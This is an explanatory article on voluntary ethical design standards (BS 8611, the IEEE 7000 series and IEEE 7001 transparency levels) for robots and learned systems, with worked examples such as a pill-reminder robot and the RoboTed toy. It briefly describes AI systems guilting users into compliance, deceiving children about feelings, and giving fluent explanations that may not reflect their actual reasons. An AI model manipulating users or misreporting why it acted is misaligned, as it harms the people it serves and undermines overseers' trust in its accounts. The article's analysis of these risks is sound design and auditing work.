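# Voluntary ethical design standards for robots and autonomous systems that learn

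## What are voluntary ethical design standards, and what makes a system learned?

Voluntary ethical design standards are documents that help designers of robots and other autonomous systems find and reduce the ethical harms their products might cause. Ethical harm means damage to psychological, societal or environmental well-being, as when a care robot deceives the person it looks after or a toy records a child. Committees of expert volunteers write the standards, and standards bodies publish them. Designers do not have to use them unless a law, licence or contract requires it. The best known are BS 8611, a British guide for robots, and the IEEE 7000 series, from an international engineers' association, which also covers software that is not part of a robot.

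Much of the method in these standards comes from safety engineering. A safety engineer lists what could go wrong with a machine, rates each danger, reduces the worst ones and tests the result. The machine then usually behaves in use much as it did in testing. But many robots now learn their behaviour from data, and their makers keep changing them after sale. Whether a developer can be held to anything in a voluntary document under those conditions depends partly on the kind of document.

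### Types of standard

The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, has a standard for writing standards, BS 0. According to the current edition, *A standard for standards* (2021), a document is a standard only if its drafters reached consensus on it and a recognised body approved it. Such a document provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for common and repeated use, and aims to bring the best achievable order to a field. Consensus means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a matter of substance, so it does not require unanimity. BSI also puts each draft out for public comment, usually for at least 60 days, and periodically reviews published standards.

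Companies can also write their own codes. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft can revise the code without an outside committee's agreement. Benchmarks, the shared test sets AI developers use to compare systems, also lack formal drafting and approval. Winfield and Studley (2023) call them informal standards in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*.

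The Bristol roboticists Winfield and Studley sort technical standards proper into five types. People can typically measure a product or a way of working against only three of them: specifications, test methods and practices.

| Type | What it contains | Example | Can anyone fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Explicit requirements for a product, system or service | ISO 13482, safety requirements for personal care robots | Yes |
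| Test method | A procedure that yields a test result | ISO/TR 23482-1, safety tests for robots under ISO 13482 | Yes |
| Practice | Instructions for carrying out some operation | IEEE 7000, a process for handling ethical concerns during design | Yes |
| Guideline | Information and options, with no required course of action | BS 8611, on the ethical design of robots | No |
| Definition | Agreed terminology | ISO 8373, the vocabulary of robotics | No |

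The last column matters most. If a specification required a home robot's arm to stop within a tenth of a second of touching a person, an inspector could time the arm and pass or fail the robot. If a guideline advised designers to consider whether an owner might grow too attached to the robot, a designer could comply by thinking about it for a minute.

BSI's own list is longer, with eight types, including an intermediate one called a code of practice. To claim compliance with a code of practice, users have to meet the relevant recommendations, but they may replace one of them with an alternative that works as well or better if they can justify the change. Guides are less strict, and BSI warns that their recommendations generally "would not support reliable claims of compliance".

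BS 8611 is a guide. The trade site MachineBuilding.net, in *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), reported that the foreword to the first edition warned readers not to quote the document as a specification or a code of practice, and ruled out claims of compliance. Under that foreword, a firm could not properly advertise a robot as "BS 8611 compliant".

### What "voluntary" means

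BSI describes British Standards as voluntary because nobody has to apply them, except in the few cases where regulation directly requires it. It adds that other parties can make a standard a commercial necessity, such as by writing it into a contract. No rule requires a manufacturer to build the WiFi standard into a new networked product, for instance, but Winfield and Jirotka (2018) observe in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* that leaving it out would be commercially unwise.

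BSI does not police the use of its standards, and a firm that declares conformity is solely responsible for that declaration. BSI has neither the power nor the resources to investigate false claims, and refers complaints to the market surveillance authorities, which for most consumer goods in the UK are local trading standards officers. Complying with a British Standard does not exempt a firm from its legal obligations.

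"Voluntary" describes the decision to adopt a standard, not how strict its text is. A voluntary specification can be as exacting as any statute, and a firm that signs a contract to meet it must meet every requirement in it. Complaints that ethical standards are toothless can confuse whether a standard is optional with whether it is strict. A maker may be free to ignore ISO 13482, but a robot can fail to meet it. Makers are also free to ignore BS 8611, and even those who adopt it cannot fail it.

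### What makes a standard ethical

In one sense, every standard is an ethical one. Winfield, in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (2019), argues that safety standards rest on the principle that products should do no harm, that quality standards such as ISO 9001 rest on the idea that shared good practice improves work, and that even the WiFi standard expresses the value of cooperation. He calls these implicit ethical standards. An explicit ethical standard addresses "clearly articulated ethical concerns", and people apply it to remove, reduce or at least highlight the potential for unethical impacts.

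That last option is easy to meet, since a document that only drew attention to a harm would qualify. Winfield also chaired the working group for one of the IEEE standards, so he is describing a movement he helped build. The line between implicit and explicit ethical standards is also unclear. Winfield and Jirotka treat the safety principle in ISO 13482 as explicit, while Winfield's later article uses the same standard as an example of the implicit kind. Separating ethical hazards from physical safety gives a clearer division. BSI (2023) does this in its description of the current BS 8611, leaving safety to the safety standards and counting psychological and social hazards as ethical ones. It adds, however, that physical hazards imply ethical hazards, so a dangerous robot is an ethical problem too.

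### From principles to the IEEE 7000 series

In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of engineering research in the UK, published five Principles of Robotics. Winfield and Jirotka counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI published by December 2017, seven of them that year. The sets overlapped a good deal in calling for designers to do no harm, respect rights and dignity, be transparent, and keep humans accountable. Designers still have to work out what to build from principles like these. Winfield and Jirotka say that ethical principles lead to standards and standards lead to regulation, though they admit that this is a simplification.

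In April 2016, BSI published BS 8611, a standard that incorporates the EPSRC principles into guidance on assessing a robot's ethical risks. Winfield thinks it was almost certainly the first explicit ethical standard in robotics. BSI revised it in 2023, mainly to help users better identify ethical risks.

Also in April 2016, the standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE SA) launched a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. More than 1,000 volunteers on thirteen committees produced a discussion document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, with over 100 issues and recommendations. Each committee also had to propose new standards. By the time of Winfield's article, fourteen working groups were drafting these standards, numbered P7000 to P7013, where the P marks a project still in draft. The initiative continues as "Global Initiative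 2.0", which IEEE SA's *IEEE CAG Approvals* lists among the 2026 renewals.

The 7000 series had twelve approved standards in late 2026. IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* lists nine of them. The other three are recent. IEEE SA (2026) published 7012 in January and approved 7014.1, *IEEE Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), in February. It added 7015 in June, according to its board approvals (2026).

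| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Steps for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | How transparent an autonomous system is, in measurable levels |
| IEEE 7002-2022 | A process for protecting data privacy |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Bias in algorithms |
| IEEE 7005-2021 | How employers handle employees' data |
| IEEE 7007-2021 | Ontologies (formal vocabularies) for ethically driven robots |
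| IEEE 7009-2024 | Fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems |
| IEEE 7010-2020 | Assessing a system's impact on human well-being |
| IEEE 7012-2025 | Privacy terms that machines can read and agree to |
| IEEE 7014-2024 | Systems that imitate empathy |
| IEEE 7014.1-2026 | Imitated empathy in general-purpose AI sold as a companion or assistant |
| IEEE 7015-2026 | Data and AI literacy |

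The twelve documents are of quite different types. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency that an assessor can measure a product against. IEEE 7000 and 7002 cover what an organisation does while designing a product. IEEE 7007 is closest to a definition, and 7010 and 7014.1 are "recommended practices". A firm's claim to follow "the IEEE 7000 series" therefore means very little unless the firm says which standard it follows.

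Nine of the original fourteen projects have reached approval. In 2026, IEEE SA still listed three more as drafts: student data, nudging by robots, and the trustworthiness of news sources. The remaining two, on personal AI agents and facial analysis, no longer appear on the portfolio list. IEEE SA authorised the privacy-terms project in December 2017 and approved the result almost eight years later, in November 2025, whereas 7014.1 took just under two years. BSI's rule of thumb is that taking more than three years is rarely acceptable. A project on the security and trustworthiness of generative models, P7018, has been open since June 2023. In 2026 IEEE SA opened P7027, on safety and trust between people and robots in homes, families and schools.

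### Who vouches for a product

If a maker claims that its robot meets IEEE 7001, any check of that claim is a conformity assessment, whether the maker does the checking or pays someone else to do it. Certification is a narrower kind of conformity assessment, in which an independent body examines the robot and gives written assurance that it meets stated requirements. Accreditation applies to the certification body, not the robot. A national accreditation body, which in the UK is UKAS, formally recognises that the certification body is competent to certify.

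Self-declaration is an accepted way to claim compliance with these standards. BSI has a long-standing public policy that a standard should generally not make claims of compliance depend on outside verification, and it keeps writing standards separate from any certification schemes that others build on them. IEEE SA runs its own certification programme, CertifAIEd, which evaluates AI systems for transparency, accountability and the reduction of bias. It lists that programme separately from the 7000 series, so readers should not take a CertifAIEd certificate as proof of conformity to IEEE 7000.

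### Four ways a robot can come by its behaviour

A learned system gets its behaviour largely from training on data and only in small part from hand-written rules. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. A learned system may or may not still be learning, and much of the difficulty for standards depends on whether it is.

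A robot in the flat of an elderly woman who lives alone might remind her to take her heart pills and be able to message her daughter. If she ignores a reminder, the robot could drop the matter, nag her, make her feel guilty or tell her daughter. Each option puts her health, independence, peace of mind or privacy at risk. Winfield and Studley say that personal care robots in private homes fall outside the regulatory oversight that would arguably cover them in a care home. That may be too strong, since general consumer law still applies, but it suggests why a voluntary standard could matter more in her home than in a hospital.

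In the simplest version, engineers wrote the robot's behaviour by hand. It reminds its user at eight o'clock, repeats the reminder twice at fifteen-minute intervals, then messages her daughter. Anyone with access to the code, including an assessor, can read that rule and argue about whether it is good. Hand-written software can still surprise its makers through bugs or rules that interact badly.

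Suppose instead that the maker trained a model on thousands of recorded mornings with human carers and froze its parameters before sale. This is a fixed model. No line of code contains the policy on nagging, and the maker knows the policy mainly through tests. The robot in the flat runs the same model that the maker tested, which makes those tests much more useful. But they may not have covered her accent, her deafness, or the week she was grieving.

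Most makers update their products before long. An update is any change that the developer or a supplier decides to make after release. It happens on a particular date and may replace the whole model overnight. Suppliers' updates are easy to overlook. If the robot's conversation runs on a language model rented from another company, that company can replace the model, and the robot may become pushier about the pills even though its maker changed nothing.

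With continued learning, a robot adjusts its own parameters, or adds to a store of experience, while it is in use, without anyone having to decide on the changes. It might learn that its user takes her pills sooner when it mentions how worried her daughter is, and so mention this every morning. An identical robot next door, used by a man who responds to jokes, might learn to tell jokes instead. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, the first edition of BS 8611 already stated that otherwise identical robots may learn differently and come to pose different risks, so designers and operators should be able to identify such changes in each robot.

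The boundary between a fixed model and continued learning is less firm than the labels suggest. A robot with frozen parameters that keeps notes on its owner, and consults them before it speaks, will also behave differently as the notes change. Real products also combine fixed and changing parts. The same robot might have a hand-written limit on the force of its arm, a fixed model for recognising pill boxes, a speech service that its supplier can change at any time, and a memory of its owner's habits that no laboratory has tested.

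## What do the standards ask designers to do?

A team designing the pill-reminding robot could follow either of two published methods. BS 8611 lists ways robots can harm people, and the team checks its design against that list. IEEE 7000 has the team find out what the people around the robot care about and turn those values into engineering requirements. Both methods identify risks and fixes, but they tend to catch different problems.

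### BS 8611: ethical risk assessment

Safety standards already deal with physical harms, such as a care robot bruising its user, but are much less help with psychological ones, such as a robot making its user feel guilty. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, raises the question of whether safety standards for service robots are enough when most of a social robot's hazards are cognitive. BS 8611 extends the vocabulary of safety engineering to cover such hazards.

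As Winfield and Winkle (2020) explain in *RoboTed*, the first edition uses "ethical hazard" for anything that could cause ethical harm. The ethical risk is how likely that harm is, given how often people encounter the hazard and how severe their exposure is. Suppose the robot has learned to mention the worried daughter every morning. Its ability to exploit the user's guilt is the hazard, and the user's distress is the harm. The risk depends on how often the robot does this and how much pressure it applies.

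Designers then carry out the assessment as they would for a lathe, starting by looking for hazards. The 2016 edition lists 20, which Winfield describes as falling into four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, addiction, loss of trust, invasion of privacy and job losses. Designers should also consider which groups of people, or animals, the robot is likely to affect.

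*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* reproduces one row of the four-page hazard table. The hazard is a robot's inappropriate trust of a human, and the associated risk is malign or inadequate human control. The suggested mitigation is a model of appropriate human control, with a comment that the robot should be able to reach a safe state whatever else it is doing. The suggested checks are software verification and expert guidance. This short entry is a useful prompt, but the pill robot's designers would still have to work out whether the daughter counts as an appropriate controller and what happens when she and her mother disagree.

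BS 8611 has two tests for acceptable risk. Designers should make ethical risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a familiar phrase in British safety law. As a general principle, a robot should also pose no higher an ethical risk than a human operator doing the same thing. The second test works fairly well for a robot that nags, because human carers also nag, but it is less helpful when no human does anything comparable, as when a child comes to believe that a machine loves her.

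The order of preference for fixes also comes from machine safety. Designers should first try to make the robot inherently ethical, and add safeguards where that is not feasible. They should also give users information, but take care that nobody faces extra risk because they cannot read the manual or hear an alarm. A separate clause covers perceived harm, because a robot that only looks dangerous can still cause fear and stress.

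Designers then have to check that the fixes work. Verification means checking that a robot meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists six methods: trying the robot out with users, asking experts for guidance, verifying the software, running compliance tests, assessing the robot's legal position, and assessing its effects on society and the economy. *LEADOR* (2021), which proposes a method for designing social robots together with their users, notes that the standard relies on user validation and expert guidance for several of its hazards.

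BS 8611's drafters acknowledged that checking a robot's ethics is hard. It requires a precise ethical specification, which may be difficult to obtain, and validation could well give different results with different users. Autonomous systems also tend to behave unexpectedly, so testers need to examine why a system made a decision as well as what it did. One suggestion is an "ethical verification system" that monitors the robot's actions independently of its main controller. A robot could have several, such as one for privacy and another for environmental effects, but its designers would then need a way to resolve conflicts between them.

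### The 2023 edition and robots that learn

The second edition replaced the first on 27 March 2023, according to BSI's *AMT/10/1*, the web page of the committee responsible. BSI revised the main table and the clauses on ethical guidelines and on verification and validation. The other changes were editorial. In its notice of the planned revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI explains that new types of robot had appeared since 2016 and brought new ethical hazards. It also warns that the proposed mitigations "may not be sufficient for all scenarios".

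The advice on learning is brief. The 2016 edition sorts a robot's learning into three classes: environmental, performance enhancement and strategy. For the robot in the flat, these might mean learning where the furniture is, finding the pill box faster, and discovering a new way to make its user take her pills. The last is the most worrying. *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (Perlongo, 2016) reports that the edition also treats self-learning systems exceeding their remits as a hazard.

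BSI did not name the learning clause among its 2023 revisions, so this advice has probably changed little. The main practical demand is that changes in each individual robot be identifiable. Somebody still has to decide whether a given change is acceptable or calls for a new assessment.

### A worked example: RoboTed

Winfield and Winkle tried the method on RoboTed, a fictional robot teddy bear. RoboTed recognises its owner's face and name, responds to hugs and tickles, tells stories and sings. It has cameras for eyes and motors that let it shuffle and crawl. A cloud service provides its speech recognition and a chatbot. In child-minder mode, parents can listen, watch and speak through the bear remotely.

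The two roboticists rated the likelihood of each risk as high, medium or low and proposed a mitigation for each. These are eight of their thirteen rows:

| Hazard | Risk | Rating | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone falls over the crawling bear | Medium | Make an audible crawling sound |
| Addiction | Child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "needs to sleep" function |
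| Deception | Child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trusting by the child | Child cannot tell which mode the bear is in | High | Signal child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices |
| Over-trusting by the parents | Parents come to rely on the child minder | High | Remove the function |
| Uncanny valley | Child finds the bear eerily lifelike and fears it | Low | Use a cartoon voice and try the bear out with children early |
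| Privacy | Someone steals images or recordings of the child | Medium | Delete personal data immediately, in a way others can audit |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can investigate an accident | High | Build in a secure local data logger |

Both psychological risks rated high come from the child-minder function. A child who thinks she is alone with her bear might tell it a secret while her parents are listening. Or she might confide something she is too embarrassed to tell her parents face to face, hoping they are listening when they are not. Winfield and Winkle thought clearer signals could reduce this confusion. They had no such fix for parents who leave the bear to watch the child, and judged that risk and its consequences so great that designers should remove the function.

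This example shows why the method is useful. A team looking only for malfunctions could easily miss the problem, because the camera and microphone might pass every technical test, and the better they worked, the more the parents would rely on them.

Some of the fixes conflict with each other, though. A bear that gets sleepy may limit obsessive play, but it also seems more alive, which makes deception harder to avoid. The data logger conflicts with the deletion of personal data, although Winfield and Winkle reduce this conflict by storing only the last few hours, and only on the bear. They don't rate the risks again to show how much would remain after the changes. Stopping a chatbot from saying "I like you" is also much easier if somebody wrote its lines than if it learned to talk from data.

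### The trouble with measuring psychological harm

Winfield and Winkle say their process is subjective and succeeds only if the team thinks critically and creatively about what could go wrong. They also found several hazards missing from the list in the first edition of BS 8611, including weak security, the uncanny valley, lack of transparency, and toys that nobody can repair or recycle.

Winfield and Winkle note that psychological hazards are especially hard to rate because there are no agreed measures for things like over-trusting. An engineer can check the temperature of RoboTed's battery against a known safe limit, but there is no such limit for how much a four-year-old may trust a bear. Cultural differences may also make the same toy riskier for some children than for others. Winfield and Winkle conclude that design teams cannot rely on their own judgement and should involve a wide range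 of potential users, with psychologists or social scientists to ask the right questions and interpret the answers. They also want teams to repeat the assessment throughout the product's life.

The three-level scale is also a problem because its ratings are meant to express likelihood, while the argument for dropping the child minder was partly about consequences. A single letter cannot distinguish a common annoyance from a rare disaster, and BS 8611's definition of ethical risk includes severity as well as frequency.

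*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) repeats the exercise on a real product, Purrble. This small plush creature vibrates with an anxious heartbeat and calms down when a child strokes it, which is supposed to calm the child too. Its program is little more than a counter that adds one point for a touch on the back and subtracts twenty when the toy is turned upside down. It has no network connection, stores no data and does not learn.

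The team listed seven psychological hazards for the toy Purrble. A child might become so dependent on it that a flat battery makes her anxious, the opposite of the toy's purpose. Other children might come to see it as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner. The team could not settle on one rating for the danger of disturbing family relationships, so it entered low, medium or high depending on circumstances.

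Winfield and colleagues say that BS 8611 alone does not easily reveal some of these harms, which are indirect consequences of having a comforting toy in the house. They credit co-authors from several fields, including psychology, with spotting them. Purrble also shows that a simple machine can cause psychological harm. The children supply the emotions themselves, so even a maker who can predict every output of the program may not know how the toy will affect a family.

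More structured brainstorming might help. In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) adapted a safety technique in which participants apply guide words such as "more", "late" and "opposite" to each function of a machine. They tried it on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, and compared the results with the hazards in the 2023 edition of BS 8611. One of Ari's functions was to offer a video call with a relative if the user looked lonely. When the group applied "more" to this function, they imagined a robot that repeatedly and wrongly detects loneliness until the user starts to doubt her own feelings.

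The group called this "erosion of confidence", one of two hazards they could not find in the standard. The other was that a robot which always offers company as a cure for a bad mood may change what socialising means to its user. The group recorded 21 applications of ethical hazards to two functions and the robot's physical design, but ran out of time before reaching a third function, reminding the user to take her medication. The participants were the five authors, who acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. The workshop therefore shows that the standard's list of hazards has gaps, but not how well the technique would work for other people.

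Reports from real projects are scarce. *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* describes the PfleKoRo project, whose developers used BS 8611 as their framework for building a nursing-care robot and ran focus groups with professional nurses. The nurses worried mostly about safety and about ending up with more work instead of less. Relatives and patients seldom raised concerns. The developers found the standard's structure helpful and liked how closely it tied ethical work to engineering. But it offered few concrete methods for carrying out each step, and they had to decide for themselves how to involve users. More recently, *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* bases its assessment of groups of cooperating robots on the 2023 edition of BS 8611.

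### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

Teams are meant to start using IEEE 7000 earlier, while they are still deciding what the product is for. IEEE approved the standard in June 2021, and the international bodies ISO and IEC adopted the same text the following year as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Spiekermann's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* lists four main processes: exploring the concept and context, eliciting and prioritising values, identifying ethical value requirements, and risk-based design. A fifth, transparency management, runs alongside them.

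In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain how these requirements work in practice, and call the approach "value-based engineering". Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard and Winkler was a member, so they are well informed but hardly neutral.

The team starts with a concept of operations, which describes how the system will work, where and for whom. It also identifies the stakeholders, including people the system affects even if they never buy or use it. For the pill robot, these would include the daughter, visiting nurses and perhaps the neighbours. A "Value Lead", who knows both moral philosophy and system design, guides the work. Managers and engineers are supposed to share responsibility for ethics, so the Value Lead is explicitly not "the person in charge of ethics".

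Team members and stakeholders then answer three questions, each from a different moral theory:

- **Utilitarianism:** which human, social or economic values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
- **Virtue ethics:** what would it do to the character of those people in the long run?
- **Duty ethics:** which personal maxims or value priorities does the team see at stake that it would want society to preserve?

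If the system will be used in a culture with its own ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question from that tradition. For the pill robot, the questions might lead people to ask whether daughters would visit less, whether users would stop keeping track of their own health, and whether it is ever right to guilt someone into taking medicine.

Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students identified 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. The team groups the answers under core values, such as privacy, and lists under each one the "value qualities" that support or undermine it, such as informed consent. It then draws on law and philosophy to add what the stakeholders missed, since few people name every principle in European data protection law unprompted.

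Spiekermann and Winkler argue that teams should not start from a ready-made list of values, because general lists miss what matters in a particular setting. They compare how two voice assistants responded in 2017 when a user said they were sad. The American Alexa replied, "I wish I had arms to cuddle you", while Yandex's Russian assistant replied that nobody had said life was fun. The first answer expresses compassion and the second toughness, and neither value appears in the widely accepted lists of AI principles.

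They also think lists bias people. One group of students read a list that included privacy, then analysed a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group did not read the list, talked to customers in the shop and decided that helpfulness mattered most. But the shop visit alone could explain the different answers.

Next, executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. Seven criteria guide them, including whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation treats people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the priorities. They also consider existing laws and ethical guidelines, which should move privacy back up the list in the fashion shop. Spiekermann and Winkler say the values are not trade-offs. That seems optimistic,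 because the ranking determines what developers build first, and they may neglect a value near the bottom when money or time runs short.

### One value, followed to a test

The central step is to turn each pair of core value and value quality into an ethical value requirement, which is more concrete than a value but not yet a technical specification. The first three rows below follow Spiekermann and Winkler's privacy example, and the other three are invented to continue it for the pill robot.

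| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Users can consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and comprehensible to laypeople |
| Testable threshold | After the consent conversation, at least 18 of 20 first-time users over 75 can name who receives recordings of their speech |
| Threat | The speech supplier starts keeping recordings for longer than the user agreed to |
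| Control | The robot sends no more speech to the supplier until the user has agreed to the new terms |

A tester could run the trial with 20 people and get a pass or a fail, which nobody could do with "respect privacy". But the team still chose the pass mark of 18 itself, and a less careful firm might settle for ten.

Some requirements need action from managers, not new technology. For example, a help button in the shop's app is useless unless the retailer hires enough staff to answer it. For the other requirements, the team identifies threats that could stop it from meeting them and designs controls against those threats. When the stakes are particularly high, as with health, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and documents the remaining risk.

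The team records this chain in a numbered "Value Register". Anyone with access can trace a feature back to the value behind it, or see why the firm left something out. If an expected benefit does not appear after release, or a new harm does, the firm can return to the register and start another round of analysis. This lets a developer respond when a product changes, provided that someone is monitoring it.

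### What happened when organisations tried it

Spiekermann and Winkler ended *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) by saying that nobody knew whether their method could succeed. By 2022 they had several case studies, and some of the lessons were about cost. At a telemedicine company, managers had fixed the business purpose before the analysis began and were reluctant to change it. UNICEF tried the method on its Yoma platform, whose chief technology officer said it would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would definitely use it again.

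Under IEEE 7000, a firm also needs partners who will give it access to their systems. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that it may have to drop some preferred suppliers or build a component itself. A toymaker that rents a chatbot from a large AI company may be unable to do either.

Spiekermann and Winkler report that the approach detects ten times more potential harms than ordinary development does and generates many more product ideas. I would expect a method that includes dozens of questions about harm to turn up more potential harms.

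 That count says little about whether users of the finished products come to less harm.

Other accounts are positive but give little detail. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports that BMW and UNICEF tested the standard successfully, though WU Vienna is Spiekermann's university. In *IEEE 7000 in practice*, an interview published by IEEE, the consultancy msg Plaut describes using the method in workshops for Austria's largest private education provider, which was getting a new business system with an AI assistant. The consultancy says the workshops identified and mitigated potential risks early.

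### Starting from harms or from values

A list of hazards helps designers consider risks they might otherwise miss. If RoboTed's designers had never thought about deception, BS 8611 would have alerted them to it. But a team may consider only the hazards on the list, and both Purrble and Ari involved harms that were not on it. A list of harms also gives designers little reason to ask whether the product is worth making, or what good it could do.

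IEEE 7000 puts those questions first. A team using it might have talked to parents before adding a child minder and found that they wanted reassurance more than a camera. But the result depends heavily on whom the team invites and how honestly its leaders rank what they hear. The team also needs to know where people will use the product. IEEE 7000 describes itself as less usable for generic products with no definite context, such as a computer chip with many uses. It suits a chatbot for medical advice better than a general-purpose model that other firms will put into teddy bears.

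Winfield and Winkle expected teams to carry out ethical risk assessment alongside values-based design. A team could check the threats in its Value Register against the BS 8611 hazards.

Neither method guarantees an ethical product. IEEE 7000 is blunter than BSI's warning about insufficient mitigations, stating that its use "cannot guarantee that the system as designed and subsequently built is ethical". According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, the outcome depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people applying the standard, and the processes do not prescribe what is ethical. Two firms could therefore follow every step and build quite different pill robots. One firm might rank independence first and build a robot that does not follow up when its user ignores a reminder, while the other ranks health first and builds one that messages her daughter.

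## How does an auditor check that a system conforms?

To certify the pill-reminding robot, an auditor could examine the robot itself, the records of how its team designed it, or the company that sells it. These can give different results, so anyone who relies on a certificate needs to know which of them the auditor examined. For example, the robot might explain every reminder clearly even though nobody assessed its ethical risks, and a company with excellent procedures can still sell a robot that makes its user feel guilty.

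### The product: IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022), comes closer to a product test than any other standard in the 7000 series. Its scope covers care robots, driverless vehicles, chatbots and medical diagnosis software, including machine learning and the data sets developers use for training. Its general principle is that people should always be able to find out why and how a system behaved as it did.

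Transparency isn't a physical quantity like energy consumption, so the working group had to find some way of measuring it. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe how the draft did this. It defined transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to somebody with a stake in the system. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that the person can understand. A pensioner and an accident investigator need very different information, so the draft had a separate scale for each of five audiences:

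- **Users** need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why.
- **The general public**, including bystanders, should at least be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Higher levels add warnings about the data it collects.
- **Safety certifiers** need evidence of how the maker verified and validated the system. Higher levels may require source code and, for learned systems, details of where the training data came from.
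- **Accident investigators** need a record of what happened.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** need all of this, plus evidence about how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

Each scale runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. These are the draft's levels for two of the audiences, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot and can play it back |
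| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

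The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets every level below it, but the users' levels are not, so a maker could offer the simulation without the manual. The final standard fills the gap at the top of the users' scale. Level 5 now requires a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context, according to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025).

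At every level, the auditor checks whether the system demonstrably has the required feature. To check level 3 for users, an auditor could wait for the pill robot to message the daughter, ask it why, and see whether it gives an explanation. Two auditors should usually agree on whether a feature is present, which is an advantage over asking them to rate a robot's openness out of ten.

A robot can offer an explanation that isn't any good. Marc Böhlen, a contributor to IEEE's ethics initiative, pointed out early on in openDemocracy's *Industry standards won't give artificial intelligence a conscience* that a robot with a "why did you do that?" button could simply reply that it did what it was programmed to do. The robot would have the button, but its answer would satisfy nobody.

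A fluent false explanation is worse, because users may believe it. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues considered the "why" and "what if" functions beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now produce an answer to either question in seconds. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a three-day itinerary in Wellington and questioned its choices. When asked why it had left out a gelato shop, ChatGPT listed reasons to go there. The researchers thought it explained its choices quite well overall, but they found no information on whether the explanations reflected the actual reasons for its recommendations.

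Winikoff and colleagues criticise IEEE 7001 for not covering whether a system's explanations are true. In the standard's worked example of a medical diagnosis system, clinicians must be able to ask "why?" and "what if?", but nothing establishes that the answers are true. One check they suggest is to create two situations in which the system behaves differently, then see whether its explanation mentions only things that were the same in both. Suppose a pill-reminder robot nags its user on Monday but not on Tuesday, although she ignored the first reminder on both days. If it explains Monday's nagging by saying that she ignored the reminder, the explanation is incomplete.

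The draft's definition is a partial defence because it requires information to be honest, which should rule out invented explanations. But an auditor would have to run tests like this one to detect them, and checking that the feature exists is much quicker.

### A teddy bear and a hospital cleaner

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate two uses of the draft. They assess RoboTed, the fictional teddy bear from the ethical risk assessment, as if it were a finished product with the recommended data logger added. They also write a specification for a robot that does not exist yet. In this example, nextVac, a fictional maker of home vacuum cleaners, wants to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its staff visit healthcare sites, decide how transparent the robot needs to be, write a product specification, then check it with a BS 8611 risk assessment. They repeat the process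 until the design is acceptable.

| Audience | RoboTed's levels | nextVac's required levels |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents covering addiction, deception and over-trust, and an online visual guide | 1 and 2: a manual on use and maintenance, and an online visual guide |
| Public | 1: announces that it is a robot when it wakes | 1 and 2: obviously a machine, with lights and sounds for its actions, visible cues to its sensors and public information on stored data |
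| Certifiers | 2: toy safety certificate and a description of the validation | 3: the same kind of evidence, plus a simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | 2: log of inputs and outputs | 3: log that also records high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2: ethical risk assessment available | 4: quality certification, risk assessment, ethical governance and full audit trails |

RoboTed talks to children through a chatbot, but its log reaches only level 2. If the bear said something that frightened a child, investigators could probably reconstruct what it heard and did, but they would have to guess why. The assessment lists the levels but includes no judgment of whether they are high enough for a toy.

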